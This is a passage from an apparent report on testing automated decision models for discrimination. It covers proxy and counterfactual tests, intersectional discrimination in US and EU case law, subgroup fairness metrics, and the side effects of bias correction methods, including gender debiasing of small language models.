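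The test becomes harder when changing one feature would change others in real life. Weerts and colleagues imagine a model that ranks applicants for a programming job by degree subject and years of experience, giving almost no weight to the subject and a lot to experience. Under the narrow test, which changes only the subject to measure how the model uses that entry, the score barely moves. But computer science students start programming earlier, so an applicant who had studied computer science instead would probably also have more experience. Kilbertus and colleagues, whose broader definition Weerts and colleagues discuss, would count that effect too, because they measure how the degree itself would change a person's chances. They could conclude that the model discriminates through the degree subject.

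In text and images, the change can be difficult to make at all. A tester can delete the word "women's" from a CV and see whether the score rises. Rewriting the CV in a "male" style is much harder, because nobody can specify exactly what that means. For images, a tester would need photographs that differ only in skin colour. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a result, may show that the model is sensitive to a person's face, but not whether skin colour is the reason.

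### Prince and Schwarcz's causal definition

Prince and Schwarcz count the use of a neutral feature as "proxy discrimination" only if the feature is useful to the company at least partly because it disadvantages a protected group. A correlation that harms the group is not enough. The feature can be useful in this way because the company intends to disadvantage the group, as with redlining, or because the protected trait itself helps to predict what the company wants to know.

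Their main example is a life insurer whose model charges members of a certain Facebook group more. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which raise the risk of some cancers. Suppose that 40% of its members carry a variant, compared with 2% of other applicants, and that 20% of carriers and 5% of non-carriers make a claim:

| | Members | Other applicants |
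|---|---|---|
| Claim rate among carriers | 20% | 20% |
| Claim rate among non-carriers | 5% | 5% |
| Overall claim rate | 11% | 5.3% |

Membership seems to double the risk, but it makes no difference once the insurer knows who carries a variant. The predictive value of membership comes entirely from genetic information, so the model discriminates by proxy on that ground.

The higher price also falls mainly on Black applicants. Prince and Schwarcz would probably class this racial effect as ordinary disparate impact rather than proxy discrimination by race, because membership would predict claims just as well among Black applicants alone. A tester can tell the two apart by adding the protected attribute to the model and checking whether the suspected proxy stops predicting. This test requires the protected attribute column, which developers often delete.

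The two authors distinguish three reasons why a protected trait may be predictive:

- The trait causes the outcome. The gene variant for Huntington's disease causes the illness, so a model without genetic data may use visits to a support group's website.
- The trait stands in for something that is hard to measure. Young women tend to drive more carefully than young men, and insurers have had little direct data on care.
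- The trait stands in for something that the company could measure but has not. If a job requires height, a model without height data may guess applicants' sex from their viewing habits, because men are taller on average.

More data can solve the last problem and sometimes the second. For example, an employer can measure height, and devices in cars now record sudden braking. More data cannot solve the first, because no neutral fact predicts Huntington's disease better than the gene. In practice the three problems overlap. Sex predicts life expectancy partly through biology, partly through habits such as smoking, and partly through social roles that are hard to quantify.

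This definition covers different cases from the European test for direct discrimination. The employer in *Dekker* wanted to avoid the cost of a maternity absence. Pregnancy would predict that cost even in an all-female workforce, so its usefulness did not come from its link with sex. Prince and Schwarcz's definition would therefore not treat the case as proxy discrimination by sex, although the EU court found direct sex discrimination. Conversely, a car insurer that used part-time work because it indicates who is female would meet their definition, but EU law would normally treat this as indirect discrimination, since many men also work part-time.

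The definition is therefore a poor guide to which label a European court would choose. It is more useful when an insurer tries to justify an indirect effect. If part-time work predicts claims only because it reveals sex, the insurer is indirectly using a factor that *Test-Achats* forbids it to use openly. If part-time workers of both sexes make fewer claims, perhaps because they drive less, the insurer has a better defence.

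### Whether a proxy can be separated from sex or race

All these tests assume that sex or race is separate from its proxy. The philosopher Lily Hu and the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann reject that assumption. As Weerts and colleagues explain, this line of criticism holds that protected characteristics are social constructs, and that a category which a tester can switch while holding everything else fixed misrepresents them. On this view, the jobs, clothes and duties that a society expects of women are part of what being a woman means there, not simply effects of being female. So a diagram with an arrow from "sex" to "career break" separates two things that partly constitute each other.

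The objection has practical consequences for the test of proxy use. Suppose that an employer interviews everyone who scores at least 65, and that a tester tries to turn a woman's CV into a man's:

| Version of the CV | Score |
|---|---|
| Original: female name, netball captain, three-year break for childcare | 58 |
| Male name | 58 |
| Male name, football captain | 61 |
| Male name, football captain, no career break | 70 |

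If a tester changes only the name, sex appears to make no difference. If the tester changes all three details, the applicant gets an interview. Which version describes the same person as a man cannot be determined from the arithmetic. Changing only the name treats sex as little more than a label, but removing the career break also gives the applicant three more years of experience.

Kohler-Hausmann also points out that nobody can change a real person's sex or race and observe what an employer would have done, so a claim about what would have happened cannot be checked directly. This problem is less serious for software, because a tester can run a model on as many altered files as needed, but the tester still has to decide which alterations to make.

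Defenders of counterfactual tests reply that making this choice explicit is an advantage. An auditor has to state which cause the test examines, whether a simple marker, such as the name, or a wider social structure, such as the unequal division of childcare. In the example, the auditor could report that the name had no effect, the sport added three points and the career break subtracted nine. Critics can then accept these figures and still dispute whether the career break should count as part of sex.

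The reply successfully defends the test but does not fully answer the objection. Reporting every version shows which features matter to the model, but someone must decide which of them count as sex. Courts have settled some of these questions one at a time. For example, they treat pregnancy as part of the ground, and the *Equality Act 2010* does the same for breast-feeding. Career breaks are different because men take them too, so a British or EU court would probably treat a penalty for taking one as indirect discrimination and ask the employer to justify it.

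Courts also continue to use hypothetical comparators, which are counterfactuals, so a tester preparing for a legal claim has to use them too, but does not have to present one altered file as the only possible comparison. The report on this CV should include all four scores, explain what changed in each version, and identify the career break as the feature the employer needs to justify.

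## Measuring disadvantage on several grounds at once

A tester who examines each ground and proxy separately can miss a group that the model treats badly. For example, an employer using the model may reject most older women but accept enough younger women and older men that the figures for sex and age look normal. In a 2015 EU survey cited by Roy and colleagues, people who had experienced discrimination attributed about a quarter of the incidents to more than one ground.

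### Cumulative, intersectional and sequential discrimination

Lawyers have no agreed vocabulary for discrimination on several grounds. Roy and colleagues use a common division into three types.

In cumulative discrimination, also called additive discrimination, a person is disadvantaged on several grounds and the disadvantages add up. For example, a minimum height for security guards disproportionately excludes women and people from countries where the average height is lower. A woman from one of these countries faces both disadvantages. She can challenge the rule as sex discrimination or as ethnic discrimination, but each claim covers only part of her disadvantage.

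In intersectional discrimination, the grounds cannot be separated. If a kindergarten bans headscarves, the ban affects Muslim women who wear them, but not Muslim men or women of other religions.

Sequential discrimination consists of several incidents over time. For example, an older disabled woman may be disadvantaged in a CV review because of her sex, in an assessment because of her disability, and in an interview because of her age. Courts find separate incidents fairly easy to handle because they can judge each on a single ground. In recruitment, however, courts usually review the final rejection, in which the three disadvantages have combined.

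Suppose women pass the CV review at 85% of the men's rate, disabled applicants pass the assessment at 85% of the rate for others, and older applicants pass the interview at 85% of the rate for younger ones. If the three traits are unrelated in the applicant pool, the final impact ratio for each ground is 0.85, which is above 0.8 when each ground is tested separately. But an older disabled woman has only 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.61 times the chance of a younger man without a disability.

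### Black women's claims in the United States

In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* (1976), Black women challenged in court the company's practice of laying off the most recently hired workers first, arguing that it continued the effects of past discrimination against Black women. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri refused to treat Black women as a separate protected class because it thought doing so would give them a "super-remedy" that Congress had not intended.

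The judge examined the two grounds separately. He rejected the sex claim, partly because General Motors had hired women for years before the Civil Rights Act of 1964. He also dismissed the race claim but suggested that the women join another lawsuit about race discrimination at the company. Their lawyers had already objected that the other case concerned race alone.

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who coined the term "intersectionality" in 1989, pointed out that the women General Motors hired before 1964 were white. A claim by Black women had therefore failed because of evidence about how the company treated white women.

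The judge also feared that combining grounds would open "Pandora's box". Wolters's *Beyond Silos* counts 17 grounds in the EU Charter's list and 131,036 ways to combine between 2 and 15 of them. But a claimant asks a court to consider only one combination, so the number is a much bigger problem for a tester who wants to check every combination.

An appeals court upheld the ruling on the layoffs in 1977 because the Supreme Court had by then protected genuine seniority systems, but the appeals court did not fully accept the judge's reasoning about combined claims. Other appeals courts later rejected that reasoning. In *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980), the Fifth Circuit held that an employer can discriminate against Black women even if it treats Black men and white women fairly. In *Lam v. University of Hawaii* (1994), the Ninth Circuit held that a lower court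 was wrong to count a law school's favourable view of an Asian man and a white woman as evidence against an Asian woman's claim, because Asian women can face stereotypes that Asian men and white women do not.

In *Frappied v. Affinity Black Hawk Gaming* (2020), the Tenth Circuit allowed women over 40 who had lost their jobs at a casino to base a claim on sex and age together, although different statutes cover the two grounds. The ruling binds only the federal courts in that circuit. Anyone testing a model for discrimination in the US should still check combinations of grounds, because employers can no longer assume that a judge will split such a claim into a separate one for each ground.

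### Parris and the headscarf cases in the EU

The leading EU case is *Parris v Trinity College Dublin* (2016). David Parris's pension scheme paid a survivor's pension only if the employee had married or entered a civil partnership before age 60. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that he was born in April 1946 and formed a civil partnership with his male partner in Britain in April 2009. Ireland did not recognise it until January 2011, when he was 64.

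Parris could therefore never have met the condition under Irish law, and neither could any gay colleague who had turned 60 before January 2011. Younger gay colleagues still had time to meet it, and heterosexual colleagues of any age had always been able to marry.

The EU's Court of Justice rejected his claim, as Howard (2024) explains in *Intersectional discrimination and EU law*. It found no discrimination based on sexual orientation, because the age limit also applied to heterosexual couples and EU law let Ireland decide when to recognise same-sex partnerships. It found no unlawful age discrimination, because the directive allows age limits in occupational pension schemes. It then held that two grounds could not combine to produce discrimination if neither did so alone.

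Juliane Kokott, the Advocate General who advised the court, had reached the opposite conclusion on all three points. She wrote that the judgment would "reflect real life" only if the court considered age and sexual orientation together.

Howard argues that the outcome in *Parris* depended on the particulars of the case, especially the rule that leaves marital status to member states, and that the directives already allow combined claims. The court has taken a second ground into account in other cases. In *Odar* (2012), on redundancy pay, it noted that severely disabled workers find it even harder to get a new job as they approach retirement. In *VL* (2021), it allowed comparisons between workers who all had disabilities. By the same method, older gay employees could compare themselves with younger gay employees.

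This is a good argument for changing the law, but it is less convincing as a description of the law today. The court stated its rule on combined grounds in general terms, and the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) still cites the rule without limiting it to pensions or marital status.

A combination of grounds can also be missed when a court considers only one of them, as happened in the EU court's headscarf cases. By 2024 the court had decided six cases in which a Muslim woman could not wear a headscarf at work, and it treated all of them as cases about religion. In *WABE* (2021), it assumed that the employer's rule was indirect religious discrimination, because the German court had found that the rule affected almost only Muslim women who wore a headscarf. It did not consider sex discrimination, because the directive does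 not cover sex and the German court had supplied too few facts. In *OP* (2023), a Belgian tribunal asked whether such a ban could be disguised sex discrimination, but the EU court declared the question inadmissible because the tribunal had not explained it well enough. No national court asked about ethnic origin.

There is a respectable argument against treating these bans as sex discrimination. Howard notes that Kokott considered a ban on religious signs capable of affecting men as much as women, and some Sikh and Jewish men do wear religious headwear. Whether a particular ban has that effect depends on the workforce. Suppose a company has 500 men and 500 women, including 50 Muslim men and 50 Muslim women, and that 20 of the Muslim women are the only employees who wear a religious sign:

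| Comparison | Share who can comply with the ban | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 96% and 100% | 0.96 |
| Muslims and all others | 80% and 100% | 0.80 |
| Muslim women and all others | 60% and 100% | 0.60 |

The ban's effect looks slight when measured by sex alone, but everyone it affects is a woman, and EU judges have often relied on the make-up of the disadvantaged group. The tester should report the effect by sex, the share of women among those affected, and the result for Muslim women.

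Even a field experiment may not show whether discrimination is additive or intersectional. Doris Weichselbaumer sent German employers applications from three fictitious women with identical qualifications. The one with a German name received a positive response 18.8% of the time, the one with a Turkish name 13.5%, and the one with a Turkish name and a headscarf 4.2%. Howard considers the result open to either interpretation. The experiment had no applicant with a German name and a headscarf, so it cannot show whether employers penalise the headscarf more heavily when a woman with a Turkish name wears it.

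### Laws that recognise combined grounds

Some legislatures have explicitly prohibited discrimination on a combination of grounds. Canada's federal human rights statute has covered the effect of a combination of grounds since 1998. Spain's equality act of 2022, Ley 15/2022, distinguishes multiple discrimination from intersectional discrimination, in which several grounds interact to produce a specific form of discrimination. Under the Spanish act, anyone defending a difference in treatment must justify it for each ground. California amended its civil rights laws in 2024 to make clear that they cover any combination of protected characteristics.

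Section 14 of Britain's *Equality Act 2010* would let a claimant combine two characteristics in a claim of direct discrimination, but fifteen years later governments had still not brought it into force.

The European Commission reported in July 2026 that neither of the EU's two directives, the Racial Equality Directive and the Employment Equality Directive, provides a legal basis for recognising intersectional discrimination. Fourteen member states explicitly recognise multiple discrimination in national legislation, but the consequences differ widely, and in some states they include heavier sanctions. Half of the fourteen reported significant difficulties in applying the concept, and five found it hard to identify a suitable comparison group.

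New EU legislation fills part of the gap. The Pay Transparency Directive of 2023, which member states had to implement by June 2026, contains the first definition of intersectional discrimination in EU law. The definition covers only combinations of sex with another ground, so it would not have covered Parris's combination of age and sexual orientation. It also applies only to pay, and the directive does not oblige employers to collect data on grounds other than sex. Two directives adopted in 2024 require member states to let their equality bodies take intersectional discrimination into account in prevention work.

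Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that lets employers use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has tested them within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. Two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories make 14 combined groups, such as Hispanic women and Asian men. The auditor compares each group's selection rate with the highest rate among them.

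The city's rules set no passing score. The auditor may leave out the impact ratio for a category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but has to explain the omission and publish the category's size and selection rate. The published figures would show a low rate for Black women even if women and Black applicants as a whole did well. The rules do not require tests by age or disability, so the figures would not show the problem in *Frappied*, which involved age.

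### Equal rates by sex and by race

Roy and colleagues show how completely tests of one attribute can fail. They imagine that police detain 100 people and use a model to flag suspected drug traffickers:

| Subgroup | People | Flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| White women | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| Black men | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| Black women | 20 | 0 | 0% |

The model flags 30 of the 60 men and 20 of the 40 women, so the rate is 50% for each sex. It also flags 30 of the 60 Black people and 20 of the 40 white people, again 50%. A tester who checks sex and race separately will find exact statistical parity, although the model flags every white woman and no white man.

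The computer scientist Michael Kearns and colleagues call this problem "fairness gerrymandering". It can arise by accident, because training a model to equalise rates for each sex and each race does not control the rates for combinations of the two. A white woman who complained separately of sex and race discrimination would face the same 50% figures that satisfied the tester.

If the rates are equal in every subgroup, they are equal in every larger group made up of those subgroups, but the reverse does not hold, as this example shows. Testing subgroups can therefore detect both cumulative and intersectional disparities if the subgroups are large enough.

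### Subgroup fairness and differential fairness

With many subgroups, a tester needs a way to summarise the results. Kearns and colleagues compare each subgroup's rate with the overall rate and multiply the gap by the subgroup's share of the population. In their measure, subgroup fairness, the result has to stay below a chosen limit γ for every subgroup s:

P(s) × |P(ŷ = 1) − P(ŷ = 1 | s)| ≤ γ

In the drug example, ŷ = 1 means the model flags someone. White women make up 20% of the detainees and their flag rate is 50 points above the overall rate, so their score is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. Black men make up 40% and their flag rate is 25 points above the overall rate, so their score is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. The other two subgroups also score 0.10, because each has ten fewer flagged people than it would at the overall rate.

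The weighted score therefore measures the share of all people who are affected, not how badly the model treats a subgroup's members. Suppose a hiring model selects half of 1,000 applicants. If it selects none of a subgroup of 10, the score is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. If it selects 195 of a subgroup of 400, the score is 0.4 × 0.0125 = 0.005. In both cases, five fewer members are selected than at the overall rate, even though the model rejects everyone in the first subgroup and selects members of the second at nearly the overall rate.

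The weighting has a statistical purpose, which is to stop a single rejected applicant from counting as a subgroup with a 0% selection rate. But legal protection does not depend on a group's size, and a limit that allows ten people to be excluded could allow every disabled Roma applicant to be excluded.

James Foulds and colleagues avoid the weighting in their measure, differential fairness. It compares every pair of subgroups, s and t, for each possible decision c:

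e^(−ε) ≤ P(ŷ = c | s) / P(ŷ = c | t) ≤ e^ε

A smaller ε allows less difference. The idea extends the four-fifths rule, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.22, since e^0.22 is roughly 1 / 0.8. It is stricter than the rule in that it also covers unfavourable decisions. If a model approves 99% of one subgroup and 95% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.96, but the model rejects members of the second subgroup five times as often, which gives an ε of 1.6.

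In the drug example, the ratio of the flagging rate for white women to that for white men is infinite because the model flags no white men. One solution is smoothing, which adds imaginary cases to each subgroup before the calculation. Adding one flagged person and one unflagged person to each subgroup makes the rates 21/22 for white women and 1/22 for white men. The ratio is then 21 and ε is about 3.0.

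Both measures ignore whether the people flagged were really traffickers. A second version by Kearns and colleagues looks only at people whose true outcome is negative, here the innocent detainees, and compares how often the model wrongly flags them. This is closer to what an innocent white woman would complain about, but it requires reliable knowledge of who was innocent. It also weights subgroups by size.

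Roy and colleagues also describe a measure for sequential decisions that carries discrimination forward from one stage to the next. In their example, 80% of men and 50% of women pass a CV review, and the second stage passes both sexes at the same rate. To score zero at the interview that follows, the employer would have to accept women at about 2.2 times the men's rate, although 1.6 times (0.8 / 0.5) would equalise their overall chances. The required ratio is higher because the measure counts the neutral second stage as a further failure. A tester who wants to find where a disadvantage arose would do better to report the pass rates at each stage and the cumulative rate at the end.

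### Small subgroups and statistical remedies

Each additional attribute divides the data further. Three attributes with two values each produce eight subgroups, and ten such attributes produce 1,024. Roy and colleagues divide the Adult dataset by race, sex and age. Of roughly 45,000 people, 22,856 are older white men, about 8,600 of whom have a high income. There are 555 young Black women, nine of whom have a high income.

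A sample of 555 people is large enough to estimate the share with a high income, which is 1.6% (95% confidence interval about 0.7% to 3.1%), far below the 38% for older white men. But equal opportunity depends on how many of the nine high earners the model classifies correctly. If it classifies six correctly, the rate is 67%, with an interval from about 30% to 93%. A developer who sets aside a quarter of the data for testing would have about two of these nine women in the test set.

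Weighting by size also makes a large disparity look small when the subgroup is small. If a model predicts a high income for 25% of people overall but for no young Black women, their subgroup fairness score is their share of the data (0.0123) times the difference in prediction rates (0.25), or about 0.003.

Unweighted measures have the opposite problem, because chance alone produces large gaps between small subgroups. Duong and Conrad (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Bias for Tabular Datasets with Multiple Protected Attributes*, warn that this biases summaries such as the largest gap upwards. Suppose a model selects each of 1,000 applicants by tossing a coin. The selection rates of two groups of 500 will differ by about 2.5 percentage points on average. If the same applicants are split into 32 subgroups of about 31 people, the highest and lowest rates will differ by about 37 points on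 average.

To estimate how large a gap chance alone could produce, a tester can shuffle the model's decisions among the applicants thousands of times and record the largest gap each time. If the real gap is bigger than nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is a poor explanation. Kristian Lum and colleagues, whose work Duong and Conrad use, proposed a correction that estimates how much the subgroup rates would vary through sampling alone and subtracts that from the observed variation. In the coin-toss example, the correction would remove almost all the variation.

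Another remedy, partial pooling, combines a subgroup's own results with an estimate based on other applicants. Suppose a model selects 2 of 10 older Black women, and the results for women, Black people and older people suggest a rate of 45%. Giving that 45% the weight of 20 people produces an estimate of (2 + 20 × 0.45) / (10 + 20), or about 37%. This estimate is more stable than the raw 20%, and the weight can be chosen using data from all the subgroups.

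But pooling can hide the effect the tester is looking for. The 45% comes from adding up the separate effects of sex, race and age, so it starts from the assumption that the combination has no effect of its own. With only ten people, that assumption largely determines the result. The report should therefore give the pooled estimate only alongside the raw count and its interval.

Duong and Conrad suggest testing each attribute separately when there are too many subgroups or when intersectional discrimination is not considered important. Having too many subgroups can make separate tests necessary in practice, but the second reason is risky because the tester usually has to look at subgroups to find out whether intersectional discrimination matters. A better compromise is to choose a few combinations of attributes in advance, based on complaints, case law or how the model works, and collect several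 years of data on them.

### Whether the metrics detect intersectional discrimination

A more basic objection is that subgroup metrics measure the wrong thing. Kanubala and Valera, in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, argue that intersectional discrimination means harm that the separate effects of each ground cannot explain, whereas the metrics respond to any gap between subgroups. To separate the two, they define an interaction effect. For selection rates by sex and race, it is:

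Interaction = P(Black women) − P(white women) − P(Black men) + P(white men)

Two invented models show how this works. Each assesses 100 applicants from each subgroup:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| White men selected | 60% | 60% |
| White women selected | 50% | 60% |
| Black men selected | 50% | 60% |
| Black women selected | 40% | 40% |
| Impact ratio by sex | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Impact ratio by race | 0.82 | 0.83 |
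| Lowest subgroup rate divided by highest | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Interaction | 0 points | −20 points |

In Model A, people lose 10 points for being a woman and 10 for being Black, so Black women lose 20. In Model B, only Black women lose points. Differential fairness has the same value for both models (ε = 0.41), so it cannot distinguish between the two patterns.

Kanubala and Valera tested the metrics on five artificial datasets of 10,000 loan applicants each. They programmed the loan decisions to contain no bias, bias by one attribute, separate (additive) biases by sex and race, only an interaction between sex and race, or both additive biases and an interaction. Scores on four metrics were lowest for the unbiased data and highest for the dataset with both. The scores were higher for additive biases alone than for the interaction alone, and they rose in much the same way when the researchers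 strengthened either kind of bias. The researchers conclude that the metrics conflate the two kinds of discrimination and are more sensitive to the additive kind.

The first conclusion is sound, and the two invented models are enough to show it without any simulation. The experiment supports the second less well. The researchers rescaled the scores so that each metric runs from 0 to 1 across the datasets, which shows their order but not the size of the original gaps. A metric that measures gaps will give a higher score to a dataset with a larger gap, whatever caused it. The rescaling also sets each metric's lowest score to zero, so a score near zero for the unbiased data does not show that the metrics avoid false alarms.

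Their definition of intersectional discrimination is also very narrow, because it requires no gap by either attribute alone. The 100 detainees fit it. Model B does not, because harm to Black women also lowers the average for women and for Black applicants. The same is true of the interaction-only dataset, whose added bias affects only Black women. *Parris*, which the researchers cite as a clear example, also does not fit. There was a gap by sexual orientation alone, since gay employees as a whole were less able than heterosexual ones to meet the pension condition. Parris lost on that ground because of how the court interpreted the law.

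The interaction effect also depends on the scale of measurement. In the height example, suppose that men average 180 cm in one country and 173 cm in another, that women average 13 cm less than men in both, and that heights in each group have a standard deviation of 7 cm. The differences in average height add up, so the interaction in centimetres is zero. But if the minimum height is 165 cm, about 98% of men in the first country and 87% in the second qualify, compared with 61% and 24% of women. The interaction is then 24 − 61 − 87 + 98 = −26 percentage points. A textbook case of cumulative discrimination therefore appears to contain a strong intersectional effect when it is measured in pass rates instead of centimetres.

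Estimating an interaction also takes more data than finding a gap. With 100 people in each subgroup, the 95% interval for Model B's interaction runs from about −39 to −1 points, which barely excludes zero. The evidence for the 20-point gap between Black women and everyone else is much stronger.

The best argument for subgroup metrics is that they reveal gaps that single-attribute tests miss. Models A and B would both pass a four-fifths check by sex and by race but fail it by subgroup. Kanubala and Valera accept that the metrics "remain valuable" and want to supplement them with causal methods that separate the effects of each attribute from the effect of their interaction.

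How much that separation matters depends on the law. In California or Canada, a Black woman rejected by either model can rely on the combination of grounds without proving that its effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects. Under *Parris*, an EU claimant must prove discrimination on at least one ground alone, so the tester needs to know how much of the gap remains when sex and race are examined separately. Howard argues that if EU law allowed combined claims, courts would no longer have to distinguish additive from intersectional discrimination. An employer would still want to know the difference when repairing the model, because Model A has two problems and Model B has one.

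## Correcting a model when the attribute and the ground differ

A developer who finds a suspicious gap between groups will usually try to close it. Most correction methods need a data column that defines the groups to equalise. If that column does not match the legal ground, the mismatch affects the model's decisions as well as the test that found the gap.

### Correction before, during and after training

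Researchers sort correction methods by the stage at which they intervene, as *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025) explains. Before training, a developer can change the data. One method, reweighting, gives some records more influence than others:

Weight = number of people expected if group and outcome were unrelated / actual number

Among the 200 job applicants in the first example, 72 of the 120 men and 32 of the 80 women counted as able to do the job. If ability were unrelated to sex, 52% of each sex would count as able, or 41.6 women. Each woman counted as able therefore gets a weight of 41.6 / 32 = 1.3, and each man counted as able gets 0.87. Among those not counted as able, women get 0.8 and men get 1.2. A model trained on the weighted records learns no link between sex and ability.

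During training, a developer can change what the model tries to minimise. A method called Prejudice Remover adds a penalty for predictions that depend on the protected attribute:

Loss = prediction error + η × dependence on the attribute

A larger η puts more emphasis on equal treatment and less on accuracy.

After training, a developer can change a model's decisions without changing the model itself. Reject option classification accepts borderline cases from the disadvantaged group and rejects those from the favoured one. A simpler version sets a separate pass mark for each group.

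Reweighting and Prejudice Remover need the protected attribute for the training records, but the finished model can often score a new applicant without it. Separate pass marks require the employer to know each applicant's group when it decides. Their practical advantage is that they do not require access to the training data, as Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023) point out for methods of this kind in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*. Separate pass marks may therefore be the only option for an employer that bought its model from someone else.

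### Equal rates by column but not by ground

The British employer in the earlier example had 1,000 applicants. Its model selected 192 of 480 non-trans women, 250 of 500 non-trans men and 2 of 20 trans women. The impact ratio for women depended on how the tester coded the trans women.

Suppose the employer now corrects the model by biological sex and selects 233 non-trans women instead of 192. Both sexes then have a selection rate of about 48.5%. The trans women still have 2 places out of 20, and because everyone else now does better on average, their impact ratio falls. If the employer corrects by trans status instead, it selects 9 trans women, and the ratio for women by biological sex gets slightly worse:

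| Correction | Women and men, by biological sex | Women and men, by gender identity | Trans applicants and all others |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.825 | 0.776 | 0.22 |
| Select 233 non-trans women | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Select 9 trans women | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In the last row, the seven additional trans women count as men under the meaning of "sex" in British law. Selecting them therefore raises the men's rate from 48.5% to 49.8%, while the women's rate stays at 40%.

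The employer could correct for both grounds together by selecting half of each of the three groups, but this would take 500 places, and the original model filled only 444. If the employer has only 444 places, selecting from each group at the same rate of 44.4% means selecting 213 non-trans women, 222 non-trans men and 9 trans women. Twenty-eight men whom the original model would have selected would then be rejected, and some of them may have a legal complaint of their own.

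### Side effects on other attributes

A correction can also miss the cause of a gap. Suppose that an employer's model marks down anyone who cares for children and otherwise treats men and women alike. More women than men are carers, so women have a lower selection rate, 38% against 46%. The employer closes the gap by selecting 40 more women, spread evenly among those it had rejected:

| Applicants | Number | Selected before | Selected after |
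|---|---|---|---|
| Men without caring duties | 400 | 200 (50%) | 200 (50%) |
| Men with caring duties | 100 | 30 (30%) | 30 (30%) |
| Women without caring duties | 200 | 100 (50%) | 113 (56.5%) |
| Women with caring duties | 300 | 90 (30%) | 117 (39%) |

Men and women now have equal rates, but women without caring duties have an advantage they did not need, and men who care for children are further behind the best-placed group than before. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that correcting for gender alone can have this effect. Removing the penalty for caring would have helped carers of both sexes.

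Chen and colleagues tested how often correcting a model for one protected attribute makes it less fair on another. They applied 11 correction methods to five datasets, including Adult and COMPAS. Each dataset had two protected attributes, sex and either race or age. They trained four types of model, corrected for one attribute and measured the gap on the other with three fairness metrics. This gave 120 scenarios for each method, each run 20 times.

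Chen and colleagues found that the gap on the other attribute widened in 57.5% of scenarios on average, and in 88.3% for the worst method. They counted any widening, however small, so a method with no effect on the other attribute could show a widening in about 50% of scenarios by chance. Their count of large and statistically significant increases is more informative. These occurred in 29.1% of scenarios on average, and in 1.7% to 69.2% depending on the method.

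Reject option classification was among the methods that did the most harm, because a model is often least certain about people who belong to one favoured and one disadvantaged group, such as white women and non-white men. If the developer corrects for sex, the method gives borderline white women the favourable decision and denies it to borderline non-white men, which widens the gap by race.

Chen and colleagues also found fewer side effects where people favoured on one attribute tended to be favoured on the other. This is plausible, because a correction for one attribute would then partly correct for the other. But the evidence is thin, because they had only ten pairs of figures from five datasets, and the two attributes were almost unrelated in all five.

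Better methods reduce the problem. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) compared several corrections and found five that worsened bias on the other attribute by no more than 5%. A developer can also correct for both attributes at once. When Chen and colleagues did this, the best method narrowed the largest gap between subgroups in 98.3% of scenarios, while reject option classification did so in only 6.7%. Accuracy fell by 2.4% on average, only slightly more than the 2.1% when correcting for one attribute. The F1 score, which also reflects how well a model finds the rarer outcome, fell by 1.7%, compared with 0.8% for one attribute.

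Correcting a model usually means that some people lose a favourable decision. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) examined seven correction methods on 12 tasks with several protected attributes. The methods generally raised selection rates for the two least privileged subgroups and lowered them for the most privileged one. The rate for the second most privileged subgroup rose about as often as it fell.

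The developer must also choose which measure of discrimination to minimise. In the example of the 100 detainees, the rates were equal by sex and by race, so a method that minimises the gap on each attribute separately would have had nothing to correct. Duong and Conrad corrected datasets by selecting which records to keep, which reduced measured discrimination by 28% on average without significantly harming the models' performance.

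### Gender corrections in language models

Developers of language models face the same difficulty, although these models usually produce text, not selection rates. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three small models from 2023 and 2024 to avoid gender stereotypes. They used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social groups. Half of the questions give too little information for an answer, so the right choice is "unknown". A model that picks a person anyway may be relying on a stereotype.

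The researchers removed the 864 questions about transgender people from the gender questions before training, then tested the models on both the removed questions and the remaining gender questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after the correction. The last column covers only questions about physical appearance whose correct answer was "unknown".

| Model | Gender | Transgender people | Physical appearance |
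|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.7 → 94.3 | 72.8 → 86.5 | 88.8 → 77.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.5 → 93.7 | 72.2 → 83.7 | 57.6 → 43.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94.1 → 98.4 | 83.3 → 85.3 | 88.1 → 85.7 |

Training on gender improved answers to questions about transgender people, but less than it improved answers to other gender questions. A developer who reported only the gender score would therefore overstate the improvement for transgender people, whom US and EU courts have protected under the ground of sex. On questions about physical appearance, all three models became more likely to choose a person when there wasn't enough evidence to do so. Appearance as such is not on Britain's list of grounds, but severe disfigurement counts as a disability.

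When the researchers combined both halves of the questions, every attribute improved in every model. The declines on disability and sexual orientation were statistically clear only for Llama. These results therefore do not show that correcting a model for gender generally makes it worse on other attributes. The models may also have become better at the question format, since the training and test questions came from the same set.

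In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) report more discouraging results. They ran 160 experiments, applying four corrections to ten small models and targeting gender, race, religion or profession one at a time. The score for the targeted dimension improved significantly in only 20.6% of the experiments. Scores for the other three dimensions became significantly worse in 31.5% of the checks.

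Their main score combines stereotyping with coherence, meaning how reliably the model prefers a relevant sentence to an irrelevant one:

Score = coherence × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

S is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers the stereotype, so 50 is ideal. A model with a coherence of 90 and an S of 60 scores 72. If a correction reduces S to 55 and coherence to 80, the score is still 72, although the model stereotypes less. A falling score may therefore mean that the correction damaged the model's general ability, which matters to users but is not evidence of more discrimination. The religion results also come from only 78 examples, and profession is not a legal ground.

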